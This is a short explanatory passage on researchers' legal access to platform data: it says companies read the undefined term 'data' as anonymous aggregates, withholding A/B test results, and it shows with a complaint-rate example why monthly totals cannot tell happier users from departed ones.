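Researchers have asked for the results of the companies' A/B tests, which would be the most valuable data for judging a ranking. The law may not entitle them to these results. It never defines "data", and companies tend to interpret the word as anonymous totals in ready-made sets, according to a summary of Annabell (2026), *Regulating a floating signifier*. If the share of users with complaints fell from 40% to 25%, researchers with only monthly totals couldn't tell whether the missing complainers were happier or had left.
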